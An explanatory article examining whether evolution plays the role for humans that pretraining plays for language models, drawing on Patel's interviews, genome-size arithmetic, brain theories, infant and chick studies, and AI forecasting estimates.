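# Is evolution the human equivalent of language-model pretraining?

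## What the comparison claims, and how Patel's view of it changed

"Evolution is our pretraining" is an analogy between human evolution and the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is meant to explain why people learn to talk, drive or program from far less data than these models need. On this view, a child starts with what natural selection has left in the genome, while a model starts from nothing, so a fair comparison would set the model's whole training against the child's whole ancestry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, put versions of this idea to his guests for about two years and rejected it in June 2026. How well the analogy holds bears on whether more of the same training could ever produce a machine that learns the way people do.

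A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random and roughly correspond to the strengths of the synapses that connect brain cells. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and train the network to predict every token from the ones before it. A loss function measures the error in each prediction, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Trillions of these predictions make up pretraining, the first and largest stage. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. After that the weights normally stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from instructions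 or examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

### The token count

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of competence. It is the subject of Patel's essay *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), since retitled *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day, roughly 105,000 hours, that comes to about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

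Patel calls this "close to a million fold", which is the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the childhood figure, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion. The hourly rate is also a guess, and the count leaves out everything a child sees and hears besides language. But the rate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to make the gap small. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar estimate of perhaps a hundred million words by age twelve. Its author thinks most of the gap comes from a combination of unfair comparisons between experienced people and untrained networks, limits on hardware and data that favour small models trained on enormous amounts of text, the brain's probable use of a learned model of the world for planning, and whatever evolution built in.

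The same contrast appears outside language. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's first sixteen years count as preparation. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

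### What evolution might have supplied

People who call evolution our pretraining can mean different things by it. One possibility is that evolution stored skills or knowledge. A newborn would then resemble a pretrained model, and childhood would be the light tuning afterwards. This would explain human sample efficiency by counting our ancestors' data as well as the child's. The child inherits the result of that earlier training, so the 200 million tokens are only the last part of an enormous training run. People might then be no better than models at learning from a given amount of data.

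On another reading, evolution found the brain's architecture and learning rule, meaning how to wire it and how its synapses should change with experience. Engineers choose the counterparts of these by hand. A child would still have to learn nearly everything within one lifetime, but with a better architecture and learning rule, and the gap in efficiency would be real. These supply a prior, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing its data. Suppose a learner must find the one correct rule among a million equally plausible ones. Each yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of candidates, so the learner needs about twenty observations. If its wiring excludes all but eight candidates, three are enough, even though the wiring doesn't indicate which of the eight is right.

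A third possibility is that evolution found the reward signals, such as pain, hunger, curiosity and the wish for approval. Pretraining uses one simple loss for every token. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher whom Patel interviewed in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, suspects that the brain has many losses. These would switch on in different areas at different ages and so act as a curriculum. A learner with such signals would learn more from each hour of experience, because they would direct it to what it most needs to learn next.

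The token comparison is unfair only if evolution gave people stored knowledge. In that case, a model trained on trillions of tokens has caught up with evolution and should from then on learn from about as little data as a person does. If evolution instead supplied a learning rule or a set of rewards, engineers lack something that more text may never give them, though it might be quite compact. This is why the answer "evolution" only relocates the question, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says. These categories overlap, since wiring that makes an infant expect solid objects to persist is part of the architecture but could equally be called knowledge about objects. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much specific content is built in, and whether it is enough to substitute for trillions of tokens.

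### Patel and his guests, 2023 to 2026

Patel raised the idea and no longer holds it. Whether he ever fully held it is harder to tell, because he made his early statements of it through a character or off the cuff in an interview. The first plain version seems to be a footnote in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a December 2023 debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic about whether larger models and more data would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind. The Believer admits that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had trained on far more data than a child encounters and was still far dumber. But the Believer then gives the stored-knowledge reading without qualification, objecting that this comparison leaves out the knowledge in our genome, "a tiny compressed distillation" of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.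 Patel did not mention the genome when he gave his own view at the end, which was that there was a 70% chance that scaling together with better algorithms and hardware would bring AGI by 2040.

In *How LLMs actually think*, a 2024 conversation with the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, Patel approached the comparison differently. He sketched a progression in where learning takes place. At first it all happened through evolution's slow hill-climbing, later it happened through adjustments to a model's weights, and increasingly it happens in context, where a learner can think about what it is reading. In this progression, evolution and pretraining are separate stages.

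In June of that year, Patel used the idea to argue with François Chollet, then at Google, who had designed a set of visual puzzles that children could do and language models could not. In *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel objected that models had only just begun to train on images, whereas "our ancestors have had to learn over billions of years of evolution" how to recognise spatial patterns. Later in the conversation, when Chollet asked to see a model succeed after training on basic knowledge alone, Patel answered that children are "just trained on what we have in our genes". Both remarks assume that genes store knowledge, but Patel also said he was playing devil's advocate, so they are weak evidence that he believed it. Chollet had already argued the opposite, that people start life with very little knowledge and a great capacity to learn, because the world changes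 too much for evolution to encode fixed knowledge of it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, disputed the other half of the analogy. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025), he told Patel that nothing in nature resembles training on examples of correct behaviour. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said. Animals learn by predicting what will happen next and by trying things, and an infant waving its arms has nobody to copy. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has argued that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error. He also refused to call pretraining a prior. A prior is a first guess at the truth, and he argued that a system that only continues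 text has no goal or outcome to check its guesses against.

Patel changed his view gradually. Patel (2025), *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, dated 4 October 2025, defends imitation as a starting point. AlphaGo, which learned Go from human games before playing against itself, was superhuman, and so was its successor AlphaZero, which used no human games. Human data was therefore dispensable, but it did no lasting harm. He treats next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. His view of evolution, however, had changed. "Evolution does meta-RL to make an RL agent," he said, meaning that selection over many lifetimes produces a creature that then learns from reward and can imitate when that is useful. Developers of language models use the opposite order, training first by imitation and then with reward. This version of his view does not involve knowledge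 in the genome.

Sutton's case concerns what an animal does during its life and doesn't address what it starts with. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, focused on this omission in Karpathy (2025), *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay prompted by the Sutton interview, and again that October in person with Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so the ability must be built in. Animals have an "outer loop of evolution" around the inner loop of a lifetime's learning, and AI companies do not run that outer loop. They train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet, which produces what Karpathy calls "ghosts" rather than animals. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", the practical way to reach a starting point with enough built-in knowledge for reinforcement learning to work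 at all.

Karpathy first said that evolution must have some way of encoding the weights of our neural networks in DNA. Patel replied that the genome is too small to specify every synapse, that a brain has to grow, and that evolution looks more like a search for the algorithm that then does the learning. Karpathy agreed. "Obviously," he said, the weights "are not stored in ATCGs", the four letters of the genetic code. He said there must be some dramatic compression, plus learning algorithms that take over after birth. The zebra example still holds, since some skills are plainly built in. But running is an old and stable need of zebras, which makes it very different from a programming language that a student picks up in a few weeks.

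Patel then drew a distinction that underlies his later position. Evolution, he told Karpathy, "gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge", while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds internal circuits for abilities such as in-context learning. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the circuits, a "cognitive core". So pretraining might match evolution in its by-product, a general ability to learn, but not in the facts. Patel also compared how much information a model stores from training and from a prompt. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version retains roughly 0.07 bits per token in its weights. Each token in its prompt adds 320 kilobytes to its working memory, about 35 million times as much. The comparison measures storage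 rather than learning, but it fits both men's impression that models seem most intelligent in context.

By November 2025 Patel was treating the idea with caution. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, he described childhood and evolution as analogies for pretraining "that people have proposed" and asked what might be wrong with them. Sutskever saw some similarities between pretraining and both, but also some big differences.

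Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most careful defence in February 2026. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, he granted Patel that models need trillions of tokens and people do not. He placed pretraining "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution", and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Models begin with random weights, he said, while a brain begins with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He thought the puzzle probably did not matter in practice. But his example of what evolution supplies is wiring, which belongs to the architecture reading, and that reading does not by itself explain why a model should need trillions of tokens to make up for the missing wiring.

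Patel asked why companies still build special practice environments to teach models to use Slack if pretraining, though perhaps wasteful because it does the work of evolution, produces a model that learns efficiently in context. Amodei answered that these environments are meant to broaden training. Early models trained on a narrow range of text generalised poorly, and GPT-2 did much better after training on a wide scrape of the web. He expects varied practice tasks to have the same effect.

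That answer did not persuade Patel. In his June 2026 essay, he lists "evolution is our pre-training" among the objections to his token count and rejects it for two reasons. The first is that the genome is too small. The second is that, even if the genome were large enough, a model that trillions of tokens had brought level with a newborn should then learn new skills easily. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, yet developers still pay many experts to produce examples for each new skill they want a pretrained model to have. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime.

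The second argument is the better one, but how much it proves depends on what counts as learning. Pretrained models do still need a lot of training to learn something through changes to their weights, but they often learn quickly in context. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a frontier model can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after one pass through its documentation. Driving is a harder case for the analogy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post criticises, replied beneath it that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The post's author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as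 well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far less driving than Waymo or Tesla has needed, but far more than the thirty hours Byrnes cited.

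## What the genome can and cannot carry

Patel's first reason for rejecting the analogy was the size of the genome. In his essay, Patel sets 3 gigabytes of DNA against frontier models that take up terabytes. His figure allows one byte for each letter of DNA, as a text file would. DNA has only four letters, so two bits are enough for each, and the 3.1 billion letters of the human genome come to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (Everyone has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds very little.)

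A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 100 trillion synapses. Identifying the neuron that one synapse leads to takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. Doing this for every synapse would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out how strong each connection is. Even if every neuron connected only to cells in its own neighbourhood of a million, each synapse would still take 20 bits, and the full list would be more than 300,000 times too long for the genome.

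Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made essentially this calculation in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", which slightly overstates his own numbers. Very small brains don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in much the same way in every individual of an inbred strain, and its genome has ample room to list every connection. A mammal's genome can hold only rules for growing the wiring, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

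Patel uses the arithmetic to argue that the real training happens within a lifetime, while Zador uses it in a paper arguing that most animal behaviour is innate. In one of Zador's examples, related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He therefore compares the training of an artificial network with evolution and learning together, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". This is close to calling evolution our pretraining, except that each generation inherits a set of wiring rules. Zador thinks the genome's limited capacity may be useful, because rules compact enough to fit are likely to be general. He points out that our genome could have been larger, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times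 the size of ours. That is weak evidence, because much of the extra DNA in such giant genomes is repetitive.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether compact rules can carry a working skill (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used two networks: a larger one that performed a task and a smaller one that played the part of the genome. Each neuron in the larger network had a label, a short string of binary digits. Given the labels of any two neurons, the smaller network produced the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generated all the larger network's weights. In each cycle, the researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could, and replaced the large network's weights with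 that approximation. They repeated this cycle 500 times on the first task.

That task was recognising handwritten digits, where guessing scores 10%. The large network had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% with ordinary training. A genome network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated a version that scored 94% before any further training. One with only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, generated a version that scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of things such as cats and airplanes, a network generated at 92-fold compression scored 76% before further training, compared with 89% after full training. Even at about 3,500-fold compression, a network generated for the video game BeamRider played almost as well from its first game as a trained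 one did.

So a genome far too small to list the connections can still produce a network that works at birth. But on the photographs, the compressed networks did not learn faster than a network with random weights. They started higher on the learning curve and then followed the same curve. This matters more for the pretraining analogy than the compression does, because inherited knowledge can explain how little data people need only if it makes new learning quick.

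Tests on new tasks gave mixed results. Starting from a genome network trained on digits slightly slowed learning on clothing pictures. Starting from one trained on the photographs cut the training needed for house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, which was as good as copying every weight. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple visual features. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting fresh. This suggests that an inherited prior helps when it is general but can slow learning when it is specific.

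The experiment also gives the genome advantages it doesn't have in nature. Information from the trained weights flows back into the small network, as if parents could pass on what they had learned. The researchers also used gradient descent for both loops because it is much faster than selection. Artificial networks are easy to compress too, since engineers can often delete 90% of the weights with little loss. Compression of a few thousandfold is still far short of 600,000-fold, although Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest workable genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

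Small language models raise a similar doubt about Patel's terabytes. At four bits per weight, the genome's 775 megabytes could hold about 1.5 billion weights. Google's Gemma 3 1B, released in 2025, takes up about half a gigabyte at that precision. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and it writes fluent prose and answers simple questions. What a model usefully learns from trillions of tokens can therefore take up less space than the human genome.

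The human genome must also specify a liver and the basic machinery of every cell, much of which we share with yeast. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, though other parts control when genes are active. When Patel asked Marblestone how many letters of DNA are used to wire the brain's innate circuits, Marblestone had no estimate. The genome is too small to hold a copy of an adult's synapses, which even Karpathy had agreed are not in DNA, but we can't tell from its size how much compressed skill evolution stored there.

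### Byrnes and Marblestone: inherited rewards, learned knowledge

In Steven Byrnes's account of the brain, the genome would need to store very little of what an adult knows. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts life like a network with random weights and at first produces outputs no more useful than chance. Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, so these parts aren't blank slates. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem because, besides running reflexes, it sends the learning parts rewards and other training signals. It might reward burying nuts in a squirrel and high status in a person, while the cortex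 runs a broadly similar algorithm in both.

This makes it hard to explain how an inherited reward could attach to something learned. If the cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that come to represent spiders will differ from person to person, so genes cannot specify in advance which ones to connect to fear. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that this is why mammals have a second, innate visual system in the brainstem. In mice, a circuit there detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

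Marblestone used a spider to explain the rest of the theory to Patel. When something small, dark and high in contrast scuttles towards your body, the innate visual system detects it and you flinch. The brainstem and hypothalamus also send a negative reward, and none of this requires any idea of what a spider is.

Meanwhile another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, is learning to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex up to a few seconds earlier. Each flinch, or its absence, serves as feedback on the prediction. By now the cortex has learned a concept of spiders that links their appearance to pictures, stories and the word itself. The neurons for this concept tend to be active before a flinch, so the predictor strengthens its connections to them. Later someone says, "There's a spider on your back." You see nothing, but the word activates the concept, which activates the predictor,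 and you feel afraid. The genome supplied a crude detector, a reflex and a place for the predictor to learn, while the knowledge of spiders came from experience.

Rewards of this kind take little space to encode. Patel remarked that a reward function can be a single line of Python, and that a thousand of them take up hardly any space. *Book review: The Heart of the Brain*, a LessWrong post, guesses, with low confidence, that a fairly complete code-like description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines. At 50 characters a line, that is a few hundred kilobytes, well under a thousandth of the genome.

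The best physical evidence comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review from February 2026, draws on atlases that sorted the cells of whole mouse brains by which genes were active in them. It reports that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat the same few types with small variations. One would expect this pattern if evolution built many special-purpose circuits in the deep regions and copied a general-purpose learner in the others.

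The review credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so its interpretation is not independent support for the theory, though the atlases are. The atlases show where cell types are most varied, but not what most of the cells do. According to The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, neurons in the mouse hypothalamus encode the intensity and duration of emotional states, so the region does more than turn instincts on and off with one cell type for each. Marblestone himself, in *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, calls the theory "far from validated in its details". His best example of a complicated internal reward is the songbird. A young bird's dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches its memory of a tutor's song, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

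Byrnes also argues from the genomic bottleneck. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations, and he doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each one's connections. If the fine wiring is random, the cells that receive these mixed signals can use them only by learning. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a comparable structure.

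Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who think the mind has more specialised innate parts. Zador's paper includes evidence for their view. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first meet them. Zador concludes that evolution provides a scaffold that the animal uses to learn particular places and faces. Byrnes can reply that the scaffold in the hippocampus is architecture, and that the brainstem directs the monkeys' attention to faces. These replies are reasonable, but they make his theory hard to refute, because a defender can credit almost any early ability to the brainstem or to learning before birth. A clear counterexample would be a useful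 behaviour that the cortex controlled before it had any chance to learn it.

### Skills too recent to have evolved

In his conversation with Patel, Ilya Sutskever took an approach that doesn't depend on how much the genome can hold. He granted that evolution may have given us a great deal for vision, hearing and movement. He said that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Our ancestors needed good eyes and balance for hundreds of millions of years, so a strong inherited prior is plausible.

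Human ancestors were not selected for their ability to write software. Sutskever argued that if people also learn quickly and reliably in a field that did not exist until recently, the likelier explanation is that they "might have just better machine learning, period". He first included language among his examples, then emphasized mathematics and coding. Those are better examples, because language is old enough for selection to have acted on it. Zador told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that circuits "primed and ready to learn language" greatly help us to acquire it.

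The argument excludes a prior about programming, but not older priors that programming can use. Mathematics may build on early systems for number and space, which Elizabeth Spelke has studied in infants. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes, went further and called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because much older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. Reading suggests how such reuse could work. It is only a few thousand years old, yet it uses much the same part of the cortex in most people. In a set of slides, Zador cites a 2016 study in which Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children before and after they learned to read. The connections of that region at age five predicted where the reading area would be at age eight, suggesting that existing wiring helped determine where the new skill developed.

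Mathematics and programming languages are also human inventions. People have kept notations that others could learn and dropped many that others could not, so culture explains part of why these subjects suit human learners.

Even so, reuse explains only part of what impressed Sutskever. A rough sense of quantity doesn't contain algebra, and someone who learns a programming language in a few weeks has to combine old abilities in ways that no ancestor did. The more general the inherited system has to be to help with every new subject, the harder it is to distinguish from a better learning algorithm. His argument is therefore stronger against a large store of inherited skills than against a few general assumptions about objects, quantities and causes. He thinks evolution also built in emotions, which are simple and broadly useful. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and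 could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever took this to mean that emotions help people judge how well they are doing long before any final result, which fits Marblestone's emphasis on rewards.

### Putting a price on evolution's work

If evolution contributed a compact learning system, we can still ask how much computation it would take to find another. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra's "evolution anchor" assumes that engineers would have to repeat the whole search. To estimate its size, Cotra added up the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons, most of them in creatures as small as worms. At about 10²⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds (a few hundred million years), the total is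 about 10⁴¹ operations.

The "genome anchor" comes to about 10³³ operations, a hundred million times fewer than the evolution anchor. It assumes that the size of what evolution found matters more than the amount of computation needed to find it. Cotra imagined a system with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes and roughly the computing power of a brain. Engineers would train it by gradient descent, but each trial would last for decades of simulated experience, because selection depends on how a whole life turns out. Neither anchor assumes that a newborn's cortex contains trained weights. Cotra gave each anchor a weight of 10% in the forecast and most of the rest to estimates based on brain size.

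Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution used is almost no guide to the amount engineers will need. In his view, engineers lack knowledge of how to build AGI, and a better idea can reduce the computation needed by an unknown amount. He noted that Moravec had made a similar comparison with biology in 1988 and forecast human-level machines by about 2010.

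Evolution's search was wasteful, which supports Yudkowsky's objection to the larger anchor. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a post about a different forecast, assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. These are lost at death, except for what culture has preserved, and selection makes one slight change to the genes. Most of the 10⁴¹ operations went into learning that was lost, and an engineer would have no reason to repeat them. The genome anchor avoids this objection, but it assumes that a byte of DNA is equivalent to one trainable number, which has little justification beyond convenience.

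Today's training runs use far less computation than either figure. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights, so training one on 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, or fewer if the model uses only some of its weights for each token. The genome anchor is about 300,000 times larger than that, and the evolution anchor about 30 trillion times larger. Models trained on this scale already do paid work, so useful AI doesn't require as much computation as either anchor. Either could still be roughly the amount needed to find a system that learns as efficiently as a child, since nobody has found one yet.

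## What newborns know and what children take in

The size of the genome doesn't show how much knowledge evolution stored there, but psychologists can look for that knowledge in newborns. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, has studied infants for more than forty years and gathered the evidence in *What Babies Know* (2022). In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she proposes that people are born with at least six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, number, geometry, agents that act to reach goals, and social beings that share experiences. Each system covers only a few abstract properties. The object system, for example, treats objects as solid and moving along connected paths. Grapes and cars both have these properties, so the system is useful wherever a child grows up.

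The systems leave out a lot that seems obvious to adults. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed, the babies did not look longer at one object than at two. Disoriented toddlers in a rectangular room use the lengths of the walls to search for a hidden toy and ignore a brightly coloured wall that would identify the right corner. Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a person, a monkey and a sheep.

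Spelke's *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024) defines a system as innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system deals with. Much of her evidence comes from animals, because researchers can't raise children in the dark. Rats raised in darkness avoid an apparent drop the first time they see one. Where researchers have compared species, the systems have similar abilities and limits, which suggests that they come from a distant common ancestor. Spelke also cites recordings from fetal mice, whose retinas produce activity resembling what an animal sees as it moves forward. She guesses that similar activity simulates moving objects. If so, evolution supplies, among other things, a way for the brain to make its own training data before birth.

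### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In a typical experiment, researchers repeat a display until the baby loses interest, then time how long the baby looks at each of two new displays. If the baby looks longer at one, the baby can tell them apart. In a violation-of-expectation study, one of the new displays shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. Researchers interpret a longer look at the impossible display as surprise.

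In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) timed how long babies, on average 49 hours old, looked at pictures. Each baby first heard two minutes of syllables in groups of a fixed number, such as four. The sounds continued while the baby saw pictures with either that number of shapes or a different one. When the numbers were 4 and 12, 15 of 16 babies looked longer at the picture that matched the sounds, as did 15 of another 16 when the numbers were 6 and 18. With 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 did, which could be chance. So newborns seem to have a sense of number that works across sight and hearing, but it is very rough. The researchers kept 48 babies and excluded 50, mostly for fussing. The observers who timed the looks did not know which picture was on the screen, so the exclusions probably did not create the effect.

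Experiments with chicks allow much stricter control, because chicks can walk on their first day and researchers can decide everything they see. Chicks also imprint on the first moving object they see and try to stay near it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object that was never hidden. Then the object moved behind one of two screens. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time beside the screen that hid it.

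The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events and no normal ones, all four chicks still searched where the object had disappeared. The groups were tiny, but every chick showed the effect over many trials. A neural network trained on the same events would soon learn that objects swap places, so the chicks' expectation is unlike pretrained weights that further training can still change. Wood and colleagues suspect that activity before hatching creates the expectation, which becomes fixed when a critical period ends and the circuit stops changing. The expectation does depend on experience in one way, since chicks that see objects jump from place to place get worse at finding hidden ones.

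### Doubts about the infant evidence

A baby can look at something for a long time out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review ten years of ManyBabies, a project in which hundreds of laboratories repeat infant experiments together. They report that the usual tasks rarely distinguish between these explanations, and that larger samples don't solve the problem. Spelke replies that studies of reaching support the findings on objects. She admits that findings about continuous motion sometimes fail to replicate when researchers use video, perhaps because cuts in films and video calls have taught babies that things on screens can jump.

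Early learning is also fast. A three-month-old has been awake for roughly a thousand hours, so what a baby knows at that age may not be innate. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks could recognise the first object they ever saw from new angles after seeing three images of it, taken 15 degrees apart. If babies learn about as quickly, some supposed core knowledge may come from a very good learning rule.

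The best-known failed replication concerns babies' preference for helpers. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape struggling up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. All twelve six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the study with advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. In the ManyBabies replication, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in 2025, just over 49% of 567 infants in 37 laboratories chose the helper. However, a later study found that eleven-month-olds look longer at helpers, so some version of the effect may be real.

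This failure damages trust in small infant studies more than it damages Spelke's theory. She does not include moral judgement among the core systems and had already suggested simpler reasons why babies might reach towards a helper. The work on chicks and dark-reared animals also doesn't depend on interpreting a baby's gaze. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that calling knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. The idea of self-generated activity before birth begins to answer this objection, but it is still mostly a guess.

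If Spelke is right, evolution supplied more than a learning rule but much less than pretraining does. A system that can't tell a duck from a shoe contains almost none of what a language model learns from text. It could still speed up learning by ruling out explanations in which objects vanish or pass through each other. But chicks and rats have much the same systems, so core knowledge can't by itself explain why people learn more than other animals do. Spelke attributes most of that difference to language, which infants have to learn. At about nine months, they begin to treat other people's words as information about the world, which gives them access to what earlier generations worked out.

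### Marcus and LeCun on innate machinery

AI researchers have argued over whether to build in something like core knowledge. In October 2017, two New York University professors took opposite sides in a debate at the university's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* Gary Marcus, a psychologist, thought deep learning would remain limited without more built-in structure. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, expected AI to acquire most of its abilities through general learning mechanisms.

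*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) uses DeepMind's game-playing systems as a test case. Engineers had built in a method for searching through possible moves, although the systems' makers said they had learned from a blank slate. Marcus's list of what else to build in includes objects, sets, places, paths and causality, and overlaps heavily with Spelke's. He added some elements of logic, such as operations on variables and a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it.

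LeCun would accept very little of this. He is known for convolutional networks, which have a useful built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. But in a discussion at Stanford in February 2018, described in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018), he called such structure a necessary evil because any assumption will be wrong for some of the data.

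Both men have since changed their views, in different ways. Marcus wants hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic rules, as he argued in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, and he regards models that write and run code as a step toward this. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn to predict the world from video and other sensory data. His 2022 plan for such a system has separate modules for perception, memory and action, and a fixed "intrinsic cost" that serves the function of pain, hunger and curiosity. That is a good deal of innate machinery, but it consists of architecture and rewards, and LeCun still expects the system to learn about objects.

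A paper that LeCun co-wrote supports that expectation. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) trained a network called V-JEPA to fill in hidden parts of videos. The network predicted an abstract summary of each missing part instead of its pixels, and it learned what the summary should contain. The researchers then tested V-JEPA with the method used on babies. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured surprise by how far its predictions were from what happened next.

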